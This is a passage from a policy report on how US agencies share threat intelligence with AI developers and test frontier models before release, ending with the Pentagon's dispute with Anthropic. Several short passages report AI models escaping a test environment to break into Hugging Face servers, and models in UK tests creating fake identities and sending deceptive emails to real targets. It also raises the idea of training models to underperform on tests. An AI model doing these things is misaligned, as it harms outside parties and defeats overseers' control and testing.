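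AI developers mostly give help through Gold Eagle rather than receive it. They benefit indirectly, because their clusters run much of the same open-source code, but the clearinghouse doesn't tell them who is trying to steal their model weights.

### Secrets that staff cannot use

An agency with a useful warning still has to get it to someone who can act on it. If the warning is classified, that person needs a security clearance. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, and American AI companies employ many researchers who are not citizens. The background investigation can take months, and a startup may have nobody who has been through one.

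The Senate Intelligence Committee believes that faster clearance decisions, or one-time "read-ins" that give a person access to a particular secret, would "dramatically enhance" the country's ability to counter these threats. The committee sees some improvement in how quickly new staff are cleared. But it also notes that the government's data on clearance times are unreliable, a problem the GAO reported in December 2025, and this makes it hard to find where the remaining delays are.

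Britain tries to get around part of the problem through a scheme called Industry 100, in which companies lend staff part-time to the UK NCSC, where they get clearances and work next to its analysts. The US Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 would use a fellowship to send intelligence employees to technology companies to gain experience.

An employee with a security clearance may still be unable to use what an agency tells them. Suppose the NSA intercepts messages about a plan to enter a developer's cluster through a maintenance contractor's account. The company's security chief hears this in a secure room, but the engineers who manage the accounts have no clearances, so the chief can't tell them why they should reset one immediately.

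To warn a company without revealing a source, an agency usually uses a "tear line". The analyst writes the full report above the line and a version with the source removed below it, such as "reset all remote-maintenance passwords and block these six addresses". The company can pass the lower part to its engineers, who can act at once but can't judge how urgent the warning is or guess where the intruder will try next. An attacker who finds all six addresses blocked on the same day may also suspect a leak, so the agency sometimes has to choose between protecting the company and protecting the source.

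### Protection for companies that share

Companies also have to share information with the government, and their lawyers tend to be the obstacle. Customers may sue a developer that hands over its logs. Sharing information with a rival could lead to an antitrust case, and what the developer tells one agency may reach a regulator. In its alert on Executive Order 14409, the law firm Pillsbury advises companies to put such sharing under legal, confidentiality and security controls.

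The main American remedy is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency CISA but is separate from it. A company that meets the Act's conditions is protected from lawsuits over sharing threat information. The government may not release the information under freedom-of-information law, and the company keeps any legal privilege over it. Regulators may not use it to punish lawful conduct, but they may use it when writing new security rules. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. This could be a lot of work for an AI developer, because the evidence of an attack may be in conversations with users.

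Protection depends on how a company sends the information. A company that reports to the government electronically normally has to use a process run by the Department of Homeland Security, and Congress barred presidents from moving that process to the NSA. Homeland Security then passes the reports to other departments, including Defense. A developer that sends its data straight to the NSA's AI Security Center may therefore have weaker protection from lawsuits than one that reports to CISA, even if the same analyst eventually reads it. K&L Gates raises a similar doubt about submissions to Gold Eagle through a university's platform.

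The 2015 Act also does not clearly cover distillation attacks. Congress excluded conduct that "solely" violates consumer terms of service or a consumer license, and a copier that pays for its accounts can argue that it has done nothing else. False identities, resold accounts and attempts to defeat safeguards weaken that argument, but a cautious lawyer would still worry that the exclusion applies.

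Antitrust law also complicates this sharing. The 2015 Act lets competitors exchange technical signs of a threat, but it does not permit them to swap customer lists or organize a boycott. The agencies want developers to pool what they know about suspicious accounts, but those accounts belong to customers, and several developers might then cut off the same reseller. The antitrust risk is probably small if developers share only technical evidence and each decides alone whom to serve. The law has not deterred them entirely, since members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats.

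The 2015 Act's short-term extensions may do more harm than these gaps. The Act lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods, with brief lapses between them. The latest stopgap moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). A developer deciding in early December 2026 whether to join a sharing program could count on the Act's protections for only about a week.

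The House has passed a defense bill that would extend the 2015 Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that 35 business associations urged Congress in November to keep that provision, but that the Senate had not begun debating its own defense bill. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the 2015 Act, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

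Companies may also worry about indirect pressure. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests that bank supervisors could start to refer to Gold Eagle in their guidance. A bank could then find it awkward to explain to its examiner why it had ignored a voluntary program.

In 2024 Australia took a different approach to companies' fear of regulators by adopting a "limited use" rule. The rule covers what a company volunteers to the Australian Signals Directorate about an incident, and what the directorate obtains with the company's consent. Other agencies that receive this information generally may not use it to take civil or regulatory action against the company, though they may use it to investigate crimes. This makes it safer for a company to ask for help quickly, but the government has stressed that the rule is not a safe harbor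 from legal liability, since a regulator can still use its own powers to demand the same facts from the company.

The Australian rule lets the directorate use information from companies for spying abroad. American law is stricter, at least as written. It lets federal agencies use what companies share for cybersecurity and a list of other purposes, including prosecuting espionage and trade secret theft, but the list does not include general foreign intelligence. In both countries, a company has little way to see how an agency has used its information.

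### A proposed NSA pilot

Senators have proposed a channel designed for AI companies. Section 701 of S. 4615, the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would give the NSA's director 180 days to start a three-year pilot program through the AI Security Center. The program would share intelligence about foreign efforts to steal from, sabotage or misuse American AI systems. The bill's definition of threat information explicitly covers distillation, which removes one of the doubts about the 2015 Act.

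Under the bill, the NSA could brief companies one at a time or in groups. It would have to write procedures for lowering the classification of reports, and the bill suggests tear lines, separate summaries and cleared company staff. Companies could use the intelligence only against malicious foreign activity. The director could not choose participants in a way that gave one a commercial advantage, or exclude a company because of its political views or those of its employees. The program also could not set standards for AI development, which should prevent the briefings from being used to regulate companies.

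The committee's report describes the pilot as being for frontier AI developers, but the bill's text covers anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI models or the infrastructure behind them, provided that they supply those services to the Defense Department or an intelligence agency. A frontier developer with no such customer could not join, even if its model weights were valuable to thieves. A developer that lost its Pentagon contracts in a dispute could also lose its place in the pilot. The text also requires a participant to be "a United States citizen", which the Senate would presumably need to clarify because the program is aimed at companies.

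A participant would need the NSA's permission to share the intelligence with anyone except other eligible companies and the intelligence agencies. A developer would therefore need permission to warn CISA, which is not an intelligence agency, or a cloud provider that was not itself eligible.

Information that companies gave the NSA would be exempt from public-records laws and keep its trade-secret protection. Section 701 does not protect the companies from lawsuits or antitrust claims, so they would still depend on the 2015 Act for that. It also does not specifically limit what the NSA may do with their information, although it gives the agency no new power to collect intelligence on Americans. The director would have to consult the intelligence community's civil liberties officer when planning the pilot, and report to Congress on its privacy safeguards at least 90 days before the pilot ended.

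### Small firms and academics

Most of these channels favor companies that already have government contracts, cleared staff, and lawyers who can negotiate the terms of a red-team exercise. A ten-person startup has none of these, and neither does a university laboratory, although the laboratory may have invented the technique that a foreign service wants. The agencies have a case for starting with the largest developers, because those companies hold the most valuable models and every extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

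Outside the pilot, the Senate committee wants the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to include academic and nonprofit researchers in their briefings and to ask them to share voluntarily what they have seen. Section 704 of the bill would have the AI Security Center offer private and academic researchers a test-bed for security research, including tests of models before release. In NSPM-11, Trump also ordered work on a reserve of AI experts from outside government whom agencies could call on when needed.

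Researchers who report flaws have limited legal protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. K&L Gates notes that this is only a policy. Any administration can change it, and it does not stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting.

For small firms, a free alert service such as the UK NCSC's Early Warning may be more realistic than a secret briefing. It notifies British organisations when the NCSC's information feeds show signs of trouble on their networks. A company registers its internet addresses and needs no clearance or government contract. The alerts are less detailed than an analyst's briefing, but they can reach thousands of organisations that analysts would not have time to visit.

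### Vetting and employees' privacy

The company agrees to these arrangements, but much of the burden of vetting falls on its employees. Applicants for a US clearance fill in a long questionnaire about relatives abroad, debts, drug use and, in some cases, mental health. A government contractor's employee who faces losing a clearance normally gets a written statement of reasons and a chance to contest it.

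NSPM-11 permits "assisting with personnel vetting" without specifying what that involves. An agency might only teach a company's recruiters to spot warning signs, which would raise few privacy concerns. It might instead check names against intelligence files and tell the company that an applicant is a risk. The company would then probably reject the applicant, who might never learn why. The memorandum does not require employees' consent or provide a procedure for correcting mistakes.

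Mistakes would fall disproportionately on AI researchers born in China. Many have the foreign relatives, travel and past employers that are the most obvious warning signs, but most have no connection to espionage. Federal law restricts discrimination by national origin or citizenship, but a rejected applicant would struggle to prove it if the reason were secret. Companies would also suffer if good researchers went elsewhere. Yet a single employee with access to the weights can do more damage than many outside hackers, so developers need to check the few people with that access. Limiting government checks to those jobs, with the employee's written consent and some form of appeal, would meet much of that need without searching intelligence files for everyone else.

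## Classified testing of models before release

The NSA helps judge how much damage an AI model could do once customers have it. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, developers can let the government test a powerful model before anyone outside the company uses it. The NSA's director uses a secret standard to decide which models are powerful enough to qualify.

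### Section 3, step by step

In section 3 of the order, the White House gave three officials 60 days to set up the system: the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary acting through the NSA's director, and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through CISA's director. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary, among others.

They first had to create a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Officials have not described the process, but in most benchmarks of this kind, testers put the model in a sealed-off network and give it tasks that a skilled hacker would find hard, such as finding an unknown flaw in a program, writing code to exploit it, and using that access to reach another machine. The score is usually the share of tasks the model completes.

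The officials then had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order concerns only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

Trump's order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult several other officials but does not need their agreement. Because the phrase follows a reference to the threshold, it could mean that the director only sets the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray reads it as a final decision on each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to cover both setting the threshold and deciding on each model. That reading is probably right, since the order names nobody else to decide whether a particular model is covered.

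A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Those partners get the model before the public does, although press accounts often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model first, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. The terms of access must cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, because someone could steal the government's copy.

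The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to give defenders a head start, so that a bank or a power company, for example, could find and fix flaws in its own systems before criminals get a model as good. Ropes & Gray points out that it could also give the chosen companies a commercial advantage over rivals.

Section 3 ends with a clause stating that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order does not penalize developers that choose not to take part. But the clause limits only what officials may do under section 3. Another part of the order preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export controls.

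Trump rejected an earlier draft on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, according to the lobbying firm BGR, while some people in the industry had wanted 14. The leading developers release new models every few weeks or months, so a model could have stopped being its company's best before a 90-day review ended. The final order also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials who must be consulted, whereas the draft had bypassed the secretary and named the director of NIST. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the two versions were otherwise substantially the same.

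### One model's path to release

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through something like this process in the summer of 2026, before officials had finished the detailed rules.

In its court filing, *Complaint* (2026), the nonprofit Protect Democracy says it believes that OpenAI privately agreed with the government in late June to limit the model to partners that officials had vetted. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) puts the restricted period at two weeks. The public release came on July 9, according to Forlini's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), so the partners probably got the model around June 25.

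Officials sent AI companies 28 messages saying which partners could have early access to a covered model, the earliest also dated June 25. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the messages from an index that the government produced in Protect Democracy's lawsuit, but does not say which model each one concerned. Some may have been about Anthropic's Mythos 5, which officials were allowing selected partners to use in June.

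A full 30-day review before June 25 would have begun on May 26, a week before Trump signed the order. The government therefore either had GPT-5.6 for less time than the order allows or got it under an older agreement. Officials and OpenAI have not disclosed the model's score on the classified benchmark, if the benchmark was used, or whether the NSA's director formally designated the model.

Under the order, a developer that wanted to release a model to its partners on March 1, 2027 could give the government access from January 30. It would have to ask before then whether the model was covered, and the order sets no deadline for the NSA's director to answer. A slow answer could delay the release even if the review took only a few days.

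### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI had been examining unreleased models for well over a year before the order. It signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, for a total of five developers, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported.

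*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. The agreements also let it test models again after release. The number of evaluations shows that developers cooperate, but not how often CAISI found a serious problem or persuaded a company to change a model.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed, so that testers can find out what the models can do. A chatbot that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and anyone who steals its weights or gets around the refusals could use that ability. Testers also look for behaviour that nobody asked for. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reported that Microsoft would work with government scientists to test its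 systems in ways that "probe unexpected behaviours" and to build shared datasets for those tests.

The agreements allow tests in classified facilities and let experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. The Commerce Department set up the taskforce in November 2024, chaired by the AI Safety Institute and with members from the NSA, CISA, the Energy Department's laboratories and other agencies. The NSA could therefore already help test commercial models, under civilian leadership, about a year and a half before Trump's order. Under section 3, the NSA's director instead decides and the civilians advise.

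### Who leads where the two overlap

Formally, the NSA's director leads in determining whether a model's hacking ability makes it a covered frontier model, and CAISI leads unclassified testing. A developer whose model is good at hacking may have to deal with both. CAISI could test the model under its own agreement, and the NSA's director could then reach a different conclusion based on the classified benchmark.

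In practice, the arrangement seems looser. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that officials from several offices would carry out the reviews. The government told Protect Democracy that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, so that office appears to handle the choice of partners. If so, the "joint" choice may mostly mean that a developer proposes some of its customers and officials approve them.

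Companies also seem to report to both testing bodies, the NSA and CAISI. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told them they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. It also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down.

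In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The article describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models and deal with an encryption crisis. He is probably right about encryption, since the NSA specializes in code-breaking. His claim about testing is harder to accept because CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, although the NSA could assign far more people to the work.

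Since October, there has also been a Super Intelligence Force, a temporary group under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. It coordinates policy but is not a regulator, and it reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists the other members Trump named: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's research chief. None of them comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

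*The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group is concentrating on how to use current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. The group does not appear to have taken over any decision about individual models. VandeHei infers that the NSA's hidden role in testing "almost certainly" influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees the agency. A few days before Trump announced the group, leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes internal and external reviews of their work. It is unclear how those reviews relate to the NSA's testing.

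### What has emerged since August

A White House official announced on August 3 that the voluntary framework was complete, and staff briefed companies on it the next day. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies also attended the briefing. The companies there agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026), but the government has not published a list of participants. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported a worry that companies that were not briefed might not join because they knew too little about the framework.

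On August 27 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was talking to developers about the testing program. He did not confirm whether it was fully running or any company had handed over an unreleased model, according to Executive Gov. The government's index is better evidence that the program was fully running. It lists messages approving trusted partners until September 17, three weeks after Kosiba spoke. The messages may well have continued after that, since Protect Democracy and the government agreed in mid-September on which documents to look for.

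According to people who described the framework to Axios, it defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define the last two conditions. Officials asked for versions as close to release as possible. During the review, the models would be held in high-security facilities with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes the quoted phrase to mean that a company's own staff might have to stop or restrict their use of the model, but it could also refer to government employees.

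Testing a nearly finished model shows officials roughly what customers will get, but it leaves little time to fix anything and does not cover what the model does while only the company is using it. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent that.

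#### The exemption for open-weight models

The framework exempts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, although the order does not mention such an exemption. Axios reported that the framework also explicitly states that it does not restrict open models after their release.

There is a practical case for the exemption. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and restricting it to trusted partners for a while would be pointless if the weights were already public. But the inability to recall an open model is also a good reason to test it before release.

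Nolan notes that the exemption covers the Chinese models that most worry Washington, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those companies were very unlikely to volunteer their unreleased models to the NSA, so exempting them probably makes little difference. The exemption matters more for American developers that might have cooperated. Some open-model companies are unhappy with it because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

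The government can still study open models after release without anyone's permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's in 2025, but it then learns of any dangers at the same time as everyone else.

#### "Access to all the models"

Kosiba wants "access to all the models" on the market. This seems to contradict the White House, which said when Trump signed the order that "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

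The two statements are easier to reconcile if Kosiba was speaking partly as a customer. Executive Gov presents his remarks as part of a plan to acquire the best AI for the NSA's own work more quickly. It notes that access could mean using a company's online service, running a model in a government facility or using one to test classified networks. A developer would want to know which of these the agency has in mind. If a developer supplies a copy for a 30-day safety review, the government should not use it for intelligence work without saying so. The public cannot check whether the framework prevents this.

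#### The refusal to publish

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Asked about the framework in August, a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. The two sides reached an agreement about documents later that month, but the administration then declined to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30, the administration withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31.

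Bot Mutiny reports that the government justified withholding the framework partly under the exemption for national security secrets. That exemption covers only properly classified information, which seems to conflict with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the document since then, or may regard only parts of it as classified. When asked for the legal authority behind the program, the government cited a draft executive order from May 24, which it also withheld. No court appears to have ruled on these claims.

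### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain tests frontier models through the AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department. The institute grew out of a task force that the government set up in 2023 with the head of GCHQ on its advisory board. It now works with the UK NCSC. In late 2024 the institute, GCHQ and the UK NCSC joined the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership with universities and other bodies.

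GCHQ therefore contributes expertise to British work on AI security, but nothing public gives its director a decision like the one Trump gave the NSA director. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so it relies on agreements with companies. Microsoft signed one at about the same time as its agreement with CAISI.

| | Executive Order 14409 | CAISI | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
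| Country | United States | United States | Britain |
| Who leads | NSA's director | Civilian office | Civilian institute |
| Main subject | Hacking ability | National security risks | Security and safety risks, including hacking |
| Access | Voluntary, up to 30 days before trusted partners | Voluntary, before and after release | Voluntary, before and after release |
| Results | No public reports known | Some published, until officials ordered a pause in June 2026 | Many published |

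The British institute publishes even embarrassing results. It disclosed that two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its hacking tests in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards. It admitted that it did not fully understand why they moved on to real targets, and it is building new network controls.

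The institute published what had happened, so other testers could learn from its mistake. An NSA test would also need models with their safeguards removed, so it could go wrong in the same way, but the agency might never tell anyone outside the government.

It is also unclear whether Britain can be a trusted partner under the American framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the British government did not respond to repeated questions about this. The British institute has tested American models before release since 2024, at first jointly with CAISI's predecessor. If the institute now counts as one of the "other trusted partners", a developer that joins the American program might have to make it wait until the NSA has finished.

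### The argument over a secret yardstick

A developer that disagrees with the NSA's decision cannot easily contest it. A model may do much better on a hacking test if the testers give it more time, better tools or a hint. A company could reasonably object that such help gave its model an unrealistic advantage, but only if it knew what the testers had done. The order tells officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) suggests that developers' staff without security clearances may never see them. Ropes & Gray adds that companies may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that they had no chance to comment publicly on the criteria.

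Outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible or whether the NSA applies it equally to rival companies. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same official sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody independent checks for errors. Protect Democracy adds that courts cannot review a decision they cannot identify, and that Congress has not seen the program's terms and so cannot oversee it.

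The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. Hickok, though critical of the order, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. If the NSA built some tasks around unfixed flaws, publishing those tasks would also reveal the flaws to attackers.

Publication would also spoil the test. Developers train their models on text from the internet, so published tasks and solutions tend to end up in the training data, and a model may then score well by remembering answers. A developer could also be tempted to seek a low score to avoid a review. It could train the model to fail the published tasks while leaving most of its hacking ability intact.

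Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers a different defense, arguing that the program's real use is to give the government an early look at what is coming, which could help with both attack and defense and which any government would want to keep private. It also says there is not much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. But if testing is so immature, the NSA's methods are more likely to contain mistakes that outside experts could find.

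These arguments justify hiding the tasks and some of the results. They are much weaker reasons for hiding who decides, how long a decision takes, or how a company qualifies as a trusted partner, because publishing those details need not reveal the tasks.

### What could be published safely

De Mooy suggests export controls as a model. For decades the US government has published the technical limits above which encryption or computer hardware needs a license, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. A company could read the rule and check the length of its encryption key to find out whether it needed a license.

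Hacking ability is harder to put into a rule like that because, unlike a key's length, it is not a fixed property of the product and can be measured only by testing. A published pass mark of 60% would mean little to a company that could not see the questions. The government could instead describe the threshold in words, for example as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. Developers could then make a reasonable guess about their own models, and attackers would learn almost nothing useful.

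Another option is to publish a threshold for the computing power used in training, above which developers could expect a review. This is simple to check but crude, since a smaller model trained mainly on code might be better at hacking than a larger general one.

Twenty-eight organizations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump on September 9 to release the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of it, but wanted the standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public. They also warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' position.

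Most of what they want looks safe to release. Officials have already gone through the framework with at least six companies, so its general procedure is already known outside the government. Publishing the deadlines, the limits on what testers may keep and any appeal process would not help anyone attack a computer. The government could also report how many models it had reviewed, how many qualified and how long the reviews took, without naming the models.

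Publishing the names of trusted partners requires more care. A list of everyone with early access to a powerful hacking model would help a thief find the least protected copy, and it would reveal some of the developers' customers. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners carries neither risk and would let an excluded company ask why it was left out.

The NSA could publish its results, without the test questions, once a model was on sale and the companies concerned had fixed any specific flaws found in testing. CAISI and its British counterpart have both published accounts of what models could do in this way. The NSA could also release old tasks when it stopped using them, so that outside experts could at least judge how well it had tested earlier models.

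### A test-bed for outside researchers

Section 704 of S. 4615 takes another approach by opening testing to more people through a test-bed for private and academic researchers. The test-bed is part of the AI Security Center's "additional functions and requirements" (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2026).

A 2024 Senate bill to create the Center had already proposed a test-bed that would give qualified researchers access to companies' proprietary models and involve coordination with NIST, according to AGORA's summary, *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505*. Congress did not include the test-bed among the Center's functions when it passed the final law that December.

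University researchers would gain the most. They can rarely afford the computing power to study the largest models, and developers seldom let them examine the weights. Through the test-bed, they could design their own hacking tests and see whether a model was as dangerous as its developer believed. They could produce independent results to compare with any that the NSA released, though they might not learn the agency's threshold.

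That depends on whether the researchers could publish. If the NSA could block a paper for vague security reasons, they would add to the agency's knowledge without giving the public a check on it. Developers would presumably also have to agree to put their models in the test-bed. A company would be reluctant to supply an unreleased model unless it trusted the agency to keep the model safe, because every researcher with access would be another person a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit.

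## How voluntary arrangements become compulsory

A developer breaks no law if it keeps its unreleased models from the NSA or ignores the agency's security advice. But other officials can restrict exports of its models, end its government contracts, bar its products from military systems, or make it fill a government order. The NSA has none of these powers, although its findings could give another official a reason to use them. In 2026 the Trump administration used or threatened to use all of these powers against one developer, Anthropic.

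### The powers other officials hold

| Power | Who decides | Legal test | How a company can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce Secretary | The technology is essential to national security, or the export may help someone make weapons of mass destruction | Request to the department; very limited court review |
| Contract termination under NSPM-11 | Defense Secretary, Director of National Intelligence or another agency head | Repeated conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies | Contract claim before an appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims |
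| Supply-chain designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Defense Secretary | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Lawsuit in a federal district court |
| Exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Head of the agency | Any person may sabotage or manipulate the product | Petition to the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Defense Production Act | President, or an official acting for the president | The order is necessary or appropriate for national defense | Request for an exception, then a lawsuit |

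Export controls reach furthest because they don't depend on a government contract. The Commerce Secretary can use an "is-informed" letter to privately notify a single company that it needs a license for something that previously needed none. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department has often sent such letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States usually counts as an export too, so a letter can stop a developer's own foreign engineers from using its model. Willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

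Congress exempted these decisions from ordinary judicial review. A company can ask the department to reconsider, but in court it would mostly have to argue that officials had violated the Constitution or acted outside the statute altogether. It could not win just by showing that the decision was unreasonable.

Contract termination affects only companies that sell to the government. In section 3(b) of NSPM-11, Trump told agency heads to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or prevent the use of an AI system on which the government's missions depend. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) says the instruction is aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their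 products. The memorandum's text is less definite. A usage limit in a contract doesn't give a company the technical means to switch a model off, though officials could argue that it still lets the company "prevent use".

The instruction also covers subcontracts. An agency head who makes an exception must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. Trump gave companies no enforceable rights under the memorandum, so a company that lost its contract would have to rely on ordinary contract law. An agency can end most contracts "for convenience", without alleging fault, and the company can then usually recover its costs but not its expected profit.

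An agency can also end a contract if the developer breaks security terms taken from the NSA's advice. In the same memorandum, Trump told the NSA's director to add to that advice by helping write baseline AI security practices for national security work and standard methods for testing AI systems.

The two supply-chain laws let the government exclude a supplier it considers dangerous. Before using section 3252, the Defense Secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress. The 2018 act requires similar steps and normally gives the company 30 days to respond, but an agency head can act first in urgent cases. The company then has 60 days to petition the appeals court (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

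The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before other orders. Congress renews this power for limited periods. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used another part of the act to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. It is unclear whether the act could make a developer supply a product it doesn't sell, such as a model without its usual restrictions.

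### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The administration's fight with Anthropic began over how the military could use its AI model, Claude. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

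Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum on February 24, 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

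Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth issued the formal designations in early March, under both section 3252 and the 2018 act. Anthropic challenged them separately, in California and Washington.

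The NSA had no known part in the designations. The memorandum supporting them came from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. In April, while the dispute was in court, the NSA was starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, according to news reports that the California court cited.

#### The California ruling

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not fit that description. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access a model after delivering it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model. It still argued that it could not trust Anthropic not to poison a future version. Lin found no factual basis for this fear. She noted that on March 4, the day after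 Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Lin also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive, and the government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that motive. This was difficult to prove because Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and Michael had written that the risk increased as Anthropic became more hostile "through the press".

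Lin also held that the government violated due process by denying Anthropic a hearing before acting. Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings with the company went beyond the statute. Lin granted Anthropic a permanent injunction but left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company lawfully. She rejected the argument that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, because Anthropic had not shown that he lacked the authority to give it.

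#### The Washington ruling

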